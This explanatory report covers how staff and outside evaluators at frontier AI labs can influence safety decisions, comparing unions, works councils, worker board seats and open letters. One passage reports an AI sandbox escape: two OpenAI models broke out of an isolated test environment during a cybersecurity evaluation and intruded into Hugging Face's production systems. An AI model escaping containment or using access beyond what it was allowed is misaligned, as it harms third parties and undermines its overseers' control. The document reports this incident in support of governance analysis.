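# Staff and Outside Voice in AI Lab Safety Decisions: One Formal Channel or Several

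## Safety decisions at AI labs and who gets a say

Frontier AI companies, or labs, are the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are among the best known. Their executives decide when to build a more powerful model, who may use it and when to stop, and a bad decision can harm people who have never dealt with the company. The labs' researchers and engineers often know things that bear on these decisions, as do the outside organisations that test the models, but few of them have a formal say. People who want to give them one can choose between a single body that represents staff on every issue and several channels, each built for a particular task.

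### The decisions and who takes them

Five kinds of decision come up repeatedly. A company decides whether to start a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. It then decides whether staff may use the model internally, which can happen well before any customer sees it, and whether to release it, and to whom. It also decides whether to pause any of this work and, when something goes wrong, whom to tell and how soon.

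The most serious incident of summer 2026 largely involved decisions other than release, which gets much of the public attention. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation in July and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. One of the two was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule about releases would not have covered it. Hugging Face contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the activity with its testing. OpenAI later deactivated the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it.

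Formally, all five decisions belong to management. A board of directors appoints the chief executive, who decides or delegates. Labs have also published safety policies in which they promise to take certain steps once a model reaches a given level of danger, but the lab itself usually judges whether a model has reached that level. OpenAI, for instance, has pledged to pause development at its "critical" risk level until it can build better controls. Several outside experts thought the Hugging Face episode might have reached that level. When Nolan wrote at the end of July, OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had.

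Governments sometimes intervene in AI labs' decisions. In 2026, US officials used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI delayed the full rollout of another model after officials had examined its capabilities. Anthropic has proposed a standing public power to stop training runs, but a narrow one. Under the draft federal bill that Wiblin attributes to the company in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the Commerce Secretary would have to take a detailed case to one federal court in Washington, show an imminent risk and prove that no milder measure would work. The order would lapse after 45 days. Employees have no role in the procedure as Wiblin describes it.

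### Voice, exit and channels

The usual terms for what employees can do about a decision they dislike come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examines how people respond when a firm or other organisation gets worse. They can leave, as when a customer buys elsewhere or an employee resigns, which Hirschman called exit. Or they can stay and try to change things, which he called voice. He defined voice broadly enough to include both a quiet word with the boss and a mass petition.

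Managers listen more to people they are afraid of losing, so the possibility of exit makes voice more effective. But where leaving is easy, people may not bother to speak, and those who care most about quality are liable to leave first, taking the best-informed criticism with them. In Hirschman's scheme, loyalty keeps people in place long enough for voice to work. Dissenters who stay can still lose influence. Hirschman pointed to officials in the Johnson administration who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed on. Their colleagues came to treat them as the house dissenters and discounted their objections as predictable.

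AI researchers have unusual leverage because they can threaten to quit. Wiblin argues that companies fear their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, because that would make talent hard to keep. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that if a dozen top researchers threaten to walk out, the company will want to negotiate regardless of what the law requires. That is plausible for top researchers, but a contractor or junior engineer has much less leverage and may have seen something just as important.

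A channel is a standing route for voice, with rules on who may use it, who receives what they say, and what the receiver must then do. People can also use voice without a channel, as when an employee stops the chief executive in a corridor to raise a concern.

Writers on participation at work commonly rank channels on a ladder by how much influence they give staff. Suppose a lab plans to let a new model run unattended on its own code. On the lowest rung, information, management tells staff about the plan, perhaps after the fact. On the middle rung, consultation, management must present the plan while it can still change and hear the response, but may then go ahead regardless. The highest rung, consent, gives the staff body a veto, so the plan cannot proceed until that body agrees. A company that only consults its staff can honestly claim to have listened to them, but employees who expected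 a veto will feel cheated.

The rung alone does not tell an employee whether a channel is any use. Four questions help with that:

- Who may use it? A route open to permanent staff may exclude contractors, former employees and outside evaluators.
- Who receives the message? A line manager, the board, a regulator and a newspaper will each do something different with it, and the receiver may be the person at fault.
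- What information do its users have? People who cannot see test results can object only in general terms.
- What must the receiver do? The duty may be to investigate, to reply with reasons or to stop work. Often there is no duty at all.

Channels also serve two different purposes, one of which is to represent what staff want. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that in February 2026 more than 100 Google AI employees wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, to demand that Google rule out surveillance of American citizens and autonomous weapons without human oversight. Employees can make such a demand without secret evidence, and its weight depends on how many of them make it and how much the company needs them.

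The other job is to pass on what someone knows. If an OpenAI engineer in July 2026 recognised traces of the break-in at Hugging Face in the logs of an internal test, she would need to tell someone who understood the evidence and could act the same day. She would not need a majority of staff to agree that she was right. She would also need protection from retaliation, meaning dismissal or other harm for having spoken.

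A representative channel, such as a union, and a reporting channel serve different purposes, and people who advise AI staff already keep them apart. An Astral Codex Ten essay sends readers who want to stay and organise to one group, and sends those thinking of quitting or whistleblowing (disclosing wrongdoing to outsiders) to Psst, a nonprofit that gives tech workers legal advice. The essay also warns that using one route can spoil another, because an employee who complains internally and later leaks is easy for the company to identify from the earlier complaint.

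### What informal voice achieved, 2024 to 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, told the New York Times that in 2023 he had directly urged the chief executive, Sam Altman, to "pivot to safety" and put more resources into safeguards. By his account, which Sherry repeats in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, Altman claimed to agree but very little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024.

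Two months later he and twelve others went public. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI companies hold a great deal of private information about the risks of their systems and have only weak obligations to share it. Employees could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements left them free to raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to deal with them. Ordinary whistleblower law helped little, since it protects people who report illegal acts and many of the risks in question broke no law. The signatories asked companies for four commitments:

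- to drop any agreement that forbids criticism over risk (the non-disparagement clause) and not to punish critics through pay they have already earned;
- to provide a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former employees can take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation;
- to support open criticism, including in public, so long as staff protect trade secrets;
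- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

They offered something in return. Once an adequate anonymous process existed, they accepted that staff should try it before going public.

Of the four questions, the list addresses in detail who may speak and who should hear them. William Saunders, a signatory who had left OpenAI that February, explained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that the aim was for concerns to get a hearing that does not depend on trusting the company to handle them alone. But none of the four commitments requires a board or regulator to investigate a concern or even answer it, so a company could have granted all four and still ignored every message.

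Four of the thirteen signatories worked at OpenAI at the time, and all four withheld their names, which was itself evidence for part of the complaint. They feared retaliation, Kokotajlo said in a New York Times report that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran as *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", but did not address any of the four demands. Google declined to comment.

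A colleague, OpenAI research scientist Joshua Achiam, raised a serious objection. He wrote that safety work depends on trust that people will keep confidences, and called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation". TIME, which quoted him, responded that his argument holds only if the company's leaders behave responsibly, which was the point in dispute. Still, Achiam had identified a real drawback. Teams that expect leaks write less down and share less, so fewer people know enough to raise an alarm.

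The letters of 2026 drew far more signatures. The first, "We Will Not Be Divided", concerned military use. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department was negotiating with Google and OpenAI. On 27 February, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures from those two companies, and the number later reached almost a thousand. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* quotes the letter, which asked the companies' leaders to "stand together" and keep refusing the same two uses. The signatories argued that the government was exploiting each company's fear that the other would give in, and that this works only while nobody knows where the others stand.

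The letter did not stop OpenAI from making a deal with the department. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70*, the department cancelled Anthropic's contract and eventually agreed one with OpenAI that allows autonomous kill chains, in which AI takes an attack from target to strike without a human decision. Protest by letter can work, though. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that in 2018 thousands of Google workers objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, and that Google let the contract expire and published principles on the use of AI. There were more protesters in 2018, and they had only one employer to persuade. The 2026 signatories had to persuade two rivals, either of which could take the work the other turned down.

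More than 1,200 people signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. When asked for comment, Google told Metz and Ghaffary only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely (*More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*).

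This letter was received more warmly than any of the others, but that is weak evidence that staff can move their employers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and Achiam. The request was directed at Washington, and endorsing it committed the companies to very little. A petition also can't show what staff as a whole want, because the views of those who didn't sign are unknown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) passes on a rough count, using LinkedIn figures for the size of each workforce, that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Senior researchers seem to have signed at a much higher rate.

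Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), his complaint was that researchers see the hazards but feel pressure to carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He did not call the safety work fake. Coxon wanted government intervention or a coordinated slowdown across the industry. In posts that the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ printed in translation, he also asked former colleagues to consider using the moment to demand different conditions instead of keeping their heads down.

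Anthropic did not immediately comment, but Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Solving alignment here means making sure that an AI far more capable than people does what its makers intend. Employees at several labs pressed their executives for a pause, according to a New York Times report in The Irish Times. Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman quickly agreed.

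Coxon probably made some of this happen sooner, but he doesn't deserve all the credit. Staff at three labs had been meeting since July to discuss the Hugging Face hack, and Anthropic had argued in June for the option of a slowdown. Altman's offer was also conditional on what competitors did. The change in procedure that followed was for outsiders, as Altman said OpenAI would join Anthropic in giving third-party evaluators more access. Employees got no new right to see a decision in advance or to receive an answer. Each person can also use Coxon's way of being heard only once and afterwards no longer sees what happens inside the lab, a drawback Hirschman would have recognised.

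The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff responds to that problem. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it two days after Coxon resigned and urged people still in their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". Its stated aims are to strengthen safeguards and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Some Google DeepMind staff have gone further and campaigned for a union. Astral Codex Ten describes the Coalition as supporting interested employees and still looking into which forms of organisation might suit them. Staff's need for protection became more pressing in October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, which the researchers say was a pretext. Labs don't have to reply to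 the Coalition, and neither The Irish Times nor Astral Codex Ten mentions a reply from any of them.

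## How industrial relations organise staff representation

In much of Europe, employees have standing representatives whom management must inform, consult and sometimes persuade, so employers can't ignore their staff as freely as AI labs can. Of the 30 countries that worker-participation.eu compares, eight, including the UK, rely essentially on unions to represent staff at the workplace. Five, including Germany, rely mainly on works councils, which all employees elect, whether or not they belong to a union. Thirteen provide for both, and the other four have elected representatives with vaguer powers.

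### The British single channel

In the traditional British arrangement, one union, or several acting together, represented staff on everything. An employer that recognised a union bargained with it over pay and consulted it about redundancies. It handled individual grievances with the shop stewards, the union members whom colleagues chose to speak for them on site. Employers were mostly free to refuse recognition. Staff at a workplace without a recognised union usually had no representative, because British law provided no second body that all staff could elect.

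In the 1970s a Labour government considered extending this arrangement to company boards. It appointed a committee under the historian Alan Bullock, which reported in January 1977. The majority wanted shareholders and employees to hold equal numbers of seats on the boards of companies with 2,000 or more employees, with a smaller group of other directors whom both sides would agree on. If a recognised union asked for worker directors, all employees would vote on whether to have them. A joint committee of the company's unions would then choose the worker directors, so employees outside the unions would have no say in who represented them.

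The committee argued for using union machinery because worker directors would need an organisation behind them. Without one, they might be isolated on the board or compete with the stewards who bargained over pay. Employers fought the plan hard, and three committee members from industry signed a minority report against it. The unions were split, since some feared that a union with directors on the board could no longer oppose the company freely. The government offered a weaker version in 1978, lost the 1979 election and never legislated.

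The main gap in Britain's single channel was that an employer that recognised no union had nobody to consult. Two European directives obliged employers to consult workers' representatives before collective redundancies and when a business was transferred, but Britain had implemented both by requiring employers to consult only recognised unions. The European Commission took Britain to the European Court of Justice and won on 8 June 1994 in two cases, C-382/92 on transfers of businesses and C-383/92 on redundancies. Britain had argued that the directives left the choice of representatives to national law and practice. The Court held that national law could not let an employer leave staff without representatives by refusing to recognise a union.

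Britain changed its rules in 1995 to allow for elected representatives. From 1999 an employer had to consult the union if it recognised one and elected representatives if it didn't. The rulings covered only two kinds of event, so they did not produce standing works councils. A 2002 directive set out a general framework for informing and consulting staff, though it gave governments wide discretion in applying it, as Addison and Teixeira note in *Workplace Employee Representation and Industrial Relations Performance*. Staff at an AI lab with no recognised union are in much the same position as the British employees whom the old rules left out, because they can't use any right that must be exercised through a union until they have one.

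### The German dual channel

Germany divides staff representation between unions, which bargain for their members, and works councils, which are independent legal bodies with duties to the whole workforce. Waas sets out the rules in *Employee Representation at the Enterprise in Germany*. Employees of a plant, office or similar unit may elect a council by secret ballot once the unit has at least five permanent staff. Agency workers can vote after three months. Executives have their own committee, which could matter at a lab where some of the people who know most about a model are senior managers.

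Council elections are optional, and many small firms never hold one. But only three employees, or a union with a single member on site, can call the meeting that appoints an election commission, and if the meeting fails to appoint one, a labour court will. Some German critics object that this lets a handful of people impose a council on a majority that doesn't want it. Council members serve for four years. They get no extra pay, but the employer covers the council's costs and, at sites with 200 or more employees, must release at least one member from ordinary work. An employer can dismiss a member only on grounds serious enough for dismissal without notice, and only with the consent of the council or a court. Punishing or favouring members because of their office is a crime.

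How much the council can do varies with the decision, and the range runs over all three rungs of information, consultation and consent:

| Decision | What the council gets | If the two sides disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Finances and business plans (firms with at least 100 employees) | Regular information and consultation, through an economic committee | Management decides |
| Closure, relocation or another major change (more than 20 employees) | Early information and consultation | Management decides, but may owe staff a compensation plan |
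| Dismissal of an employee | A hearing beforehand and, on certain grounds, a right to object | A dismissal without a hearing is void; after an objection, an employee who sues can stay in the job until the court rules |
| Recruitment or transfer (more than 20 employees) | Advance notice with documents, and a right to refuse consent on certain grounds | Management must ask a labour court to override the refusal |
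| Working hours, rules of conduct, devices that monitor staff | Full codetermination | A conciliation committee decides |

On the matters in the last row, German courts let the council propose its own rules and take them to the conciliation committee without waiting for management to act. The council may not call a strike over any of these matters, and it must keep business secrets. The law also requires both sides to cooperate "in a spirit of mutual trust".

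According to Waas, councils have weaker rights over business decisions partly because the German constitution protects the freedom to run an enterprise. A works council at a German AI lab could probably delay a new system for logging what researchers do at their terminals, but it would have no comparable power over a training run or a release, which look like ordinary business decisions under these rules. The strongest rights in the best-known system of workplace representation therefore cover few of the decisions that matter most for AI safety.

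In Germany, unions rather than works councils negotiate pay and hold the right to strike. They usually negotiate for a whole industry, and their agreements take precedence over works council agreements. Fornasier (2020), in *The German System of Employee Representation at the Workplace in Comparative Perspective*, describes unions as the private enforcers of the works council law, because they can start council elections, challenge the results, and go to court against an employer or a council that grossly breaks the rules. Many council members also belong to a union. Waas cites a union federation's estimate of about 70 per cent.

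A works council deals with one site, but staff in large German companies also have a separate right to elect members of the supervisory board, who take part in decisions about the entire company. The supervisory board appoints and monitors the executive board, which runs the company, and can dismiss it. Staff elect a third of the supervisory board in firms with 500 to 2,000 employees and half of it in bigger ones. Even when staff elect half, shareholders can still prevail, because their representatives can choose the chair if the two sides fail to agree on one, and ties are settled in the shareholders' favour. Only an older law for coal, iron and steel adds neutral members to a board with equal numbers from each side. Under the Bullock plan, unions would have filled the workers' seats, whereas in Germany the workforce votes on them.

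Sources use the labels "single channel" and "dual channel" differently. The *European Company Survey 2009* by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working life, classes Germany as a "single channel" country because works councils are the only body that represents staff inside the workplace. It puts the UK in a dual-channel group, after legal changes introduced consultation bodies alongside unions. Fornasier describes the same German arrangement but calls it a two-channel system because he also counts the unions that bargain from outside the workplace. This report calls Germany dual-channel and traditional Britain single-channel.

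### One body or two

Supporters of the union as sole channel argue mainly from power. A union can call a strike but a German works council can't, so an employer who listens to a council and then disagrees often has little to fear. A union also has a clear mandate, since its members chose to join it. And an employer facing one body can't play it off against another. This worry goes back at least to the nineteenth century, when, as Fornasier recounts, some German employers set up factory committees to bypass unions. August Bebel, a leading Social Democrat, called such committees a "sham constitutional fig leaf".

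German unions also complain that councils look after their own site at the expense of employees elsewhere. The same could easily happen at AI labs. If one lab slows down while its rivals carry on, its own staff lose out, so a council that answers only to them has a reason to resist slowing down. The employees who signed the military-use letter in February 2026 faced a similar difficulty. A union with members at several labs could at least make the same demand of all of them.

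The first argument for a second body is that a union leaves many workers out. According to Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, only about 15 per cent of German workers belong to a union, but works councils cover about 40 per cent. Management can also show a council plans that it would never send to a union's whole membership, because the council's members are few and bound to secrecy. This partly answers Achiam's objection about broken confidences.

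Management may also find it harder to capture two bodies than one, that is, to win over the representatives who should be checking it. If a works council stops challenging management, a union can still criticise the council or take it to court. This protection is far from perfect. Germany has both channels, yet managers at Volkswagen paid large sums to works council leaders and took them on luxury trips in exchange for their support. Fornasier regards such cases as isolated, though he says they have alienated some workers and unions from the councils at big companies.

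Freeman and Lazear (1995), in *An Economic Analysis of Works Councils*, also point out that people who dislike their jobs or hold minority views are especially likely to run for office, which can leave a council in the hands of a small clique. They suggest choosing members at random, as courts choose jurors, or limiting the time members can spend away from their normal work. On a safety question the lone dissenter may be right, so a lab that wants warnings has less reason to fear such people than one that wants a fair sample of staff opinion.

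### Why employers rarely build a strong council

Freeman and Lazear explain why companies mostly don't set up councils without a law, even if councils make companies run better. A council changes both how much the firm and its staff produce together and how they divide it, and the firm may prefer a larger share of a smaller total.

Let x be the amount of power the council has. R(x) is the joint surplus, roughly what firm and staff gain by working together that they could not get apart. A little council power raises it, because staff share what they know and decisions improve. Too much lowers it, because management loses control of decisions, so R rises to a peak and then falls. The staff's share of the surplus, t(x), keeps rising with x because stronger bargainers get more. The firm keeps (1 − t)R, and it will choose the x at which that amount stops growing:

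(1 − t)R′ − t′R = 0, or R′ = t′R / (1 − t)

R′ and t′ are the rates at which surplus and share rise with x. Everything on the right of the second equation is positive, so R′ is positive too. The joint surplus is therefore still growing when the firm stops adding power.

As an invented example, suppose the joint surplus is R = 100 + 40x − 20x² and the staff's share of it is t = 0.2 + 0.2x. The firm's part is then 80 + 12x − 24x² + 4x³, which is largest when x² − 4x + 1 = 0, at x of about 0.27. The staff's part is 20 + 28x + 4x² − 4x³, which is largest when 3x² − 2x − 7 = 0, at x of about 1.90. The joint surplus is largest at x = 1.

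| | Council power x | Joint surplus | Firm's part | Staff's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No council | 0 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Firm's choice | 0.27 | 109.3 | 81.6 | 27.7 |
| Largest joint surplus | 1 | 120 | 72 | 48 |
| Staff's choice | 1.90 | 103.9 | 43.7 | 60.2 |

The firm gains only 1.6 from the council it likes best. Elections, meetings and working time have a fixed cost whatever the council's powers, and if that cost is more than about 2.1, the firm is better off with no council. With a fixed cost of 5, the joint surplus at x = 1 would still be 115, well above the 100 without a council, but the firm would refuse to have one. Staff would also choose the wrong amount of power, taking so much that the joint surplus fell almost to its level without a council.

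Freeman and Lazear conclude that a push has to come from outside, usually from the law. They also show that firm and staff would want the same thing if an outside agreement fixed the staff's share of the surplus, say at 30 per cent, whatever the council's power. Both would then want the biggest joint surplus and would choose x = 1. In the example the firm would get 84 and staff 36, so each does better than with no council. This is one reason to think that councils work best where somebody else settles pay, as German unions do for whole industries. Freeman and Lazear doubt that pay is ever completely separate from a council's dealings with the firm. Managers told interviewers that councils traded their legal rights for extra money, for instance by giving way on holiday dates.

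The same reasoning can lead unions to oppose councils. Union leaders who expect a strong council to take over part of their role will want a weaker one than would be best for employees, so a union's opposition does not prove that a council would be bad for staff.

American experience in the 1920s fits the model. Many firms set up councils voluntarily, and at their peak the councils covered about 10 per cent of the workforce in manufacturing, mining, transport and utilities. Employers gave the councils a right to be consulted but no access to the company's financial records. Most firms abandoned them within years. Workers complained that the councils had no real power, and when business worsened, many employers withdrew even these limited powers and cut wages and jobs unilaterally. An AI lab that voluntarily creates a staff safety council can abolish it in the same way, and will be most tempted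 to do so when competition is fierce.

Later German evidence is consistent with this. *Are the firm owners really worse off with a works council* (2023) reports that earlier studies found lower profits at establishments with councils, as the model predicts if councils increase the total gains but shift them towards staff. These are correlations, and councils may be more common where staff are already unhappy with management. Van den Berg and colleagues, whose 2013 study Addison and Teixeira summarise, found that consultation bodies were associated with worse company performance in Germany, Austria and the Netherlands but much better performance in Britain and Ireland. They attribute the difference to consultation being voluntary in Britain and Ireland, where the firms that adopted it were those that expected to benefit.

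An obvious weakness of the model is that it doesn't let staff pay the firm to accept a stronger council, for example by taking lower wages. In the example, moving from the firm's choice to x = 1 costs the firm 9.6 and gains staff 20.3, so such a deal could leave both better off. Freeman and Lazear acknowledge that they rule this out by giving the two sides a single tool for both creating and dividing the surplus. Such deals are hard to make in practice, but well-paid AI researchers might find them easier than factory workers did.

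The larger problem for AI safety is that R counts only gains to the firm and its staff, while the harm from a catastrophe would fall mostly on other people. If a council made a lab more careful at some cost to its revenue, outsiders might want the council to have more power than x = 1, the level at which the joint surplus peaks. They would want it to have less if staff with large shareholdings used it to speed up releases.

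Part of the argument for councils is that they let staff check what managers tell them, a benefit that doesn't depend on power. Freeman and Lazear imagine a firm whose managers sometimes say that times are hard and everyone must work faster. Staff can't check this, and managers would gain by saying it in good times too, so staff ignore them. If staff value a normal pace at 10, a fast pace at 6 and losing their jobs at 2, they will insist on the normal pace whenever they think the chance of good times is above (6 − 2)/(10 − 2), or one half. If times are good 80 per cent of the time, they are right to hold out, and get 8.4 on average, but the firm closes in the other 20 per cent. With a council that can read the accounts, staff know when the warning is true and speed up only then. Their average rises to 9.2 and the firm survives.

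A lab could have the same trouble when it tells its staff that a model is safe enough to release, or that a rival is about to overtake it. Employees have no particular reason to believe either claim unless someone they trust has seen the test results. A right to information would solve much of this problem, and management would give up less control than it would by granting a veto.

### What studies of European workplaces found

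Addison and Teixeira compared types of representation using the 2013 European Company Survey, which interviewed managers at about 27,000 establishments. Managers were less likely to describe relations with staff as good where staff had representatives, by about 2 percentage points for council-type bodies and 5 points for unions. High sickness absence was more common with either type, and neither made it easier to keep staff. Among the roughly 13,000 establishments with some formal representation, councils did better than unions by 3 to 5 points on working climate, absence and motivation.

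All those figures come from managers' opinions, and managers may well prefer a body that cannot strike and seldom opposes them. Strikes are a more objective measure, though Addison and Teixeira had data on them for only about 1,400 establishments. A strike was 8 to 9 percentage points more likely where union members held most of the seats on a council. That may mean relations were worse, or just that the council was more willing to press its case.

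Workplaces with both a union and a council are the most relevant to the choice between one channel and two. Addison and Teixeira found that the combined effect was not simply the sum of the two separate effects. Relations looked worse when the union was the more important body and better when the council was. Forth, Bryson and George, using the survey's 2009 round, found that workplaces with both bodies were more likely than those with neither to have a strained climate, but less likely to have trouble keeping staff. This would fit Hirschman's account if people were arguing instead of leaving. A lab that wants its safety researchers to stay should perhaps accept some strain.

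In *What Do Workers Want?* (2021), Addison and Teixeira analysed the survey's interviews with employee representatives in the 28 countries then in the EU. More than 70 per cent wanted their body to be more involved in decisions. Representatives on works councils were 9 percentage points less likely to want this than those in union bodies, after allowing for differences such as size and sector. Representatives who were satisfied with the information they got from management were 27 points less likely to want more involvement than those who were not, three times the difference between works councils and union bodies. The gap between the two types of body disappeared where representatives did not trust management.

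These results are correlations from a single year, and Addison and Teixeira say they can't claim that more works councils would close the gap. Firms with open managers may both share more information and have less demanding representatives. Wanting less involvement is also an odd measure of success, since a representative who has given up or grown too close to management would also want less.

Britain no longer had a single channel of staff representation by the time anyone studied it in this way. In *21st-Century Models of Employee Representation*, Charlwood and Terry (2007) used the 2004 Workplace Employment Relations Survey, a national survey of British workplaces, to compare union representation, non-union representation and hybrids of the two. The hybrids compared well. This too is a correlation, and workplaces with both kinds of representative may have differed in size, industry or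 management from those with one or none.

Addison and Teixeira report polling in which the largest group of American employees, 39 per cent, said they would vote for both a union and a separate employee association. Another 35 per cent would vote for an association alone and only 2 per cent for a union alone, while 14 per cent were content with what they had and the rest were undecided. The wording of the question affects such answers. In a different survey, 52 per cent chose a joint committee with management and 23 per cent a union, but support for a union rose by 8 points when the question described it as an employee organisation that would negotiate with management.

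### What seats on the board change

The effects of board seats are easier to isolate because a 1994 German reform changed the rules only for new corporations. Until then, every German stock corporation, even a small one, had to give workers a third of its supervisory board seats. The reform kept that duty for existing corporations but abolished it for those founded after 10 August 1994, unless they grew past 500 employees. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) compared corporations founded shortly before the cut-off with those founded shortly after. As a check, they made the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect. Companies on either side of the date should otherwise be much alike, so a lasting difference between them probably comes from the board seats. This is much closer to evidence of cause and effect than the surveys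 are.

Worker directors made no detectable difference to wages. The estimate was close to zero and precise enough for Jäger and Schoefer to rule out an increase of more than about 4 per cent, whereas studies of American unions typically find a union pay advantage of 10 to 20 per cent. The workers' share of revenue did not change either. The study found no sign of the effect some economists had predicted, that investors would hold back money for fear that workers would seize the returns. Output per worker was 2 to 8 per cent higher with worker directors, according to a summary from the Cato Institute (2021), and neither revenue nor employment fell. Long-term capital stocks were 40 to 50 per cent higher according to the non-technical summary of the original paper, but Jäger and Schoefer's later review reports only slightly higher capital intensity, so the safer reading is that board seats did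 not deter investment.

Studies of other countries have found similar results. Finland introduced a right to worker representation in firms with at least 150 employees in 1991, and Jäger and Schoefer report small gains in wages and larger ones in productivity. Finnish firms and their staff negotiate the form of representation, and they usually agree on a softer arrangement based on sharing information. Firms did not keep their headcount just under 150 to avoid the law, as they might have if it were expensive. Research on large French companies after 2015 also found little effect, despite France's more hostile labour relations. A comparison across 14 European countries, covering ten major reforms between 1960 and 2019, detected no significant change in wages or growth, but its margins of error are wide.

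These studies measured pay, investment and output, so they don't show whether worker directors make a company more cautious about harm to the public, which anyone proposing them for an AI lab would want to know. They do weaken the objection that a few staff seats would drive away the capital a lab needs.

Jäger and Schoefer give three reasons why the effects are so small. Workers nearly always hold a minority of board seats, so they can be outvoted. Many European workplaces already involve staff informally, so formal rights add less. Worker directors also operate alongside industry-wide bargaining and strong labour law, which may already deal with the problems they would otherwise address. Jäger and Schoefer advise caution in applying the results to the United States, where most of these supports are missing and where several of the leading AI labs are based.

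## Collective bargaining over safety at AI labs

Staff at Google DeepMind's London office hope to win the first recognised union at a frontier AI lab. If they succeed, Google will have to engage in collective bargaining, which means negotiating with a union that represents a defined group of staff, called the bargaining unit. British and American law both let employees force an employer to bargain, but only over certain subjects, and most decisions about AI models are not among them.

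### The DeepMind campaign

The organisers are mainly worried about military use, not about a model escaping human control. In February 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED investigation, says organising began that month. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*.

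In early May the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite asked Google to recognise them jointly for about 1,000 staff tied to the London office. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that 98 per cent voted in favour, but the voters were CWU members at DeepMind. Google pointed out to Fortune (2026) that staff as a whole had not voted. People who have already joined a union usually want their employer to recognise it, so the figure is weak evidence of what their colleagues want.

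DeepMind's leadership refused union recognition on 19 May but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. That opened an extendable window of 20 working days, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). The company told staff by email that the talks could lead to a formal vote of all eligible employees within months. tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu* reports that it also promised to treat staff the same whether or not they joined a union.

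The talks produced no agreement. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that can order an employer to recognise a union. John Chadfield of the CWU complained that management had left the matter to human resources staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith throughout and had listened to employees who opposed a union as well as to those who wanted one.

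On 1 December, Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the vote was coming soon and put the bargaining unit at 1,200 people. She writes for a pro-union outlet and gives no date for the vote. WIRED reported roughly 1,000 staff in "product-focused roles". If the unit covers only those roles, it may exclude some safety researchers.

### What the unions need to win

According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the CAC accepts an application only if the union is independent of the employer, the employer has at least 21 workers, and at least 10 per cent of workers in the proposed bargaining unit already belong to the union. The government can lower the 10 per cent threshold to as little as 2 per cent, though in August Covington's *UK Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) still described the cut as a future change.

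The law dropped two other requirements on 6 April 2026, a month before the DeepMind request. According to the government notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), unions no longer have to show in advance that most of the unit would probably support them, and they need only a simple majority of the votes cast. Previously, the yes votes also had to make up at least 40 per cent of the whole unit, which meant at least 480 in a unit of 1,200. Under the new rule, if 600 people vote, 301 yes votes are enough.

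The organisers hope for a turnout above half. A union that won with 301 votes would have the legal right to speak for all 1,200, but management could reasonably ask how many of the others shared its views on weapons contracts. Google can't dilute support by hiring in the meantime because, according to Thompsons' *Trade Union Recognition*, employees who join after the CAC receives an application don't count towards the unit and can't vote.

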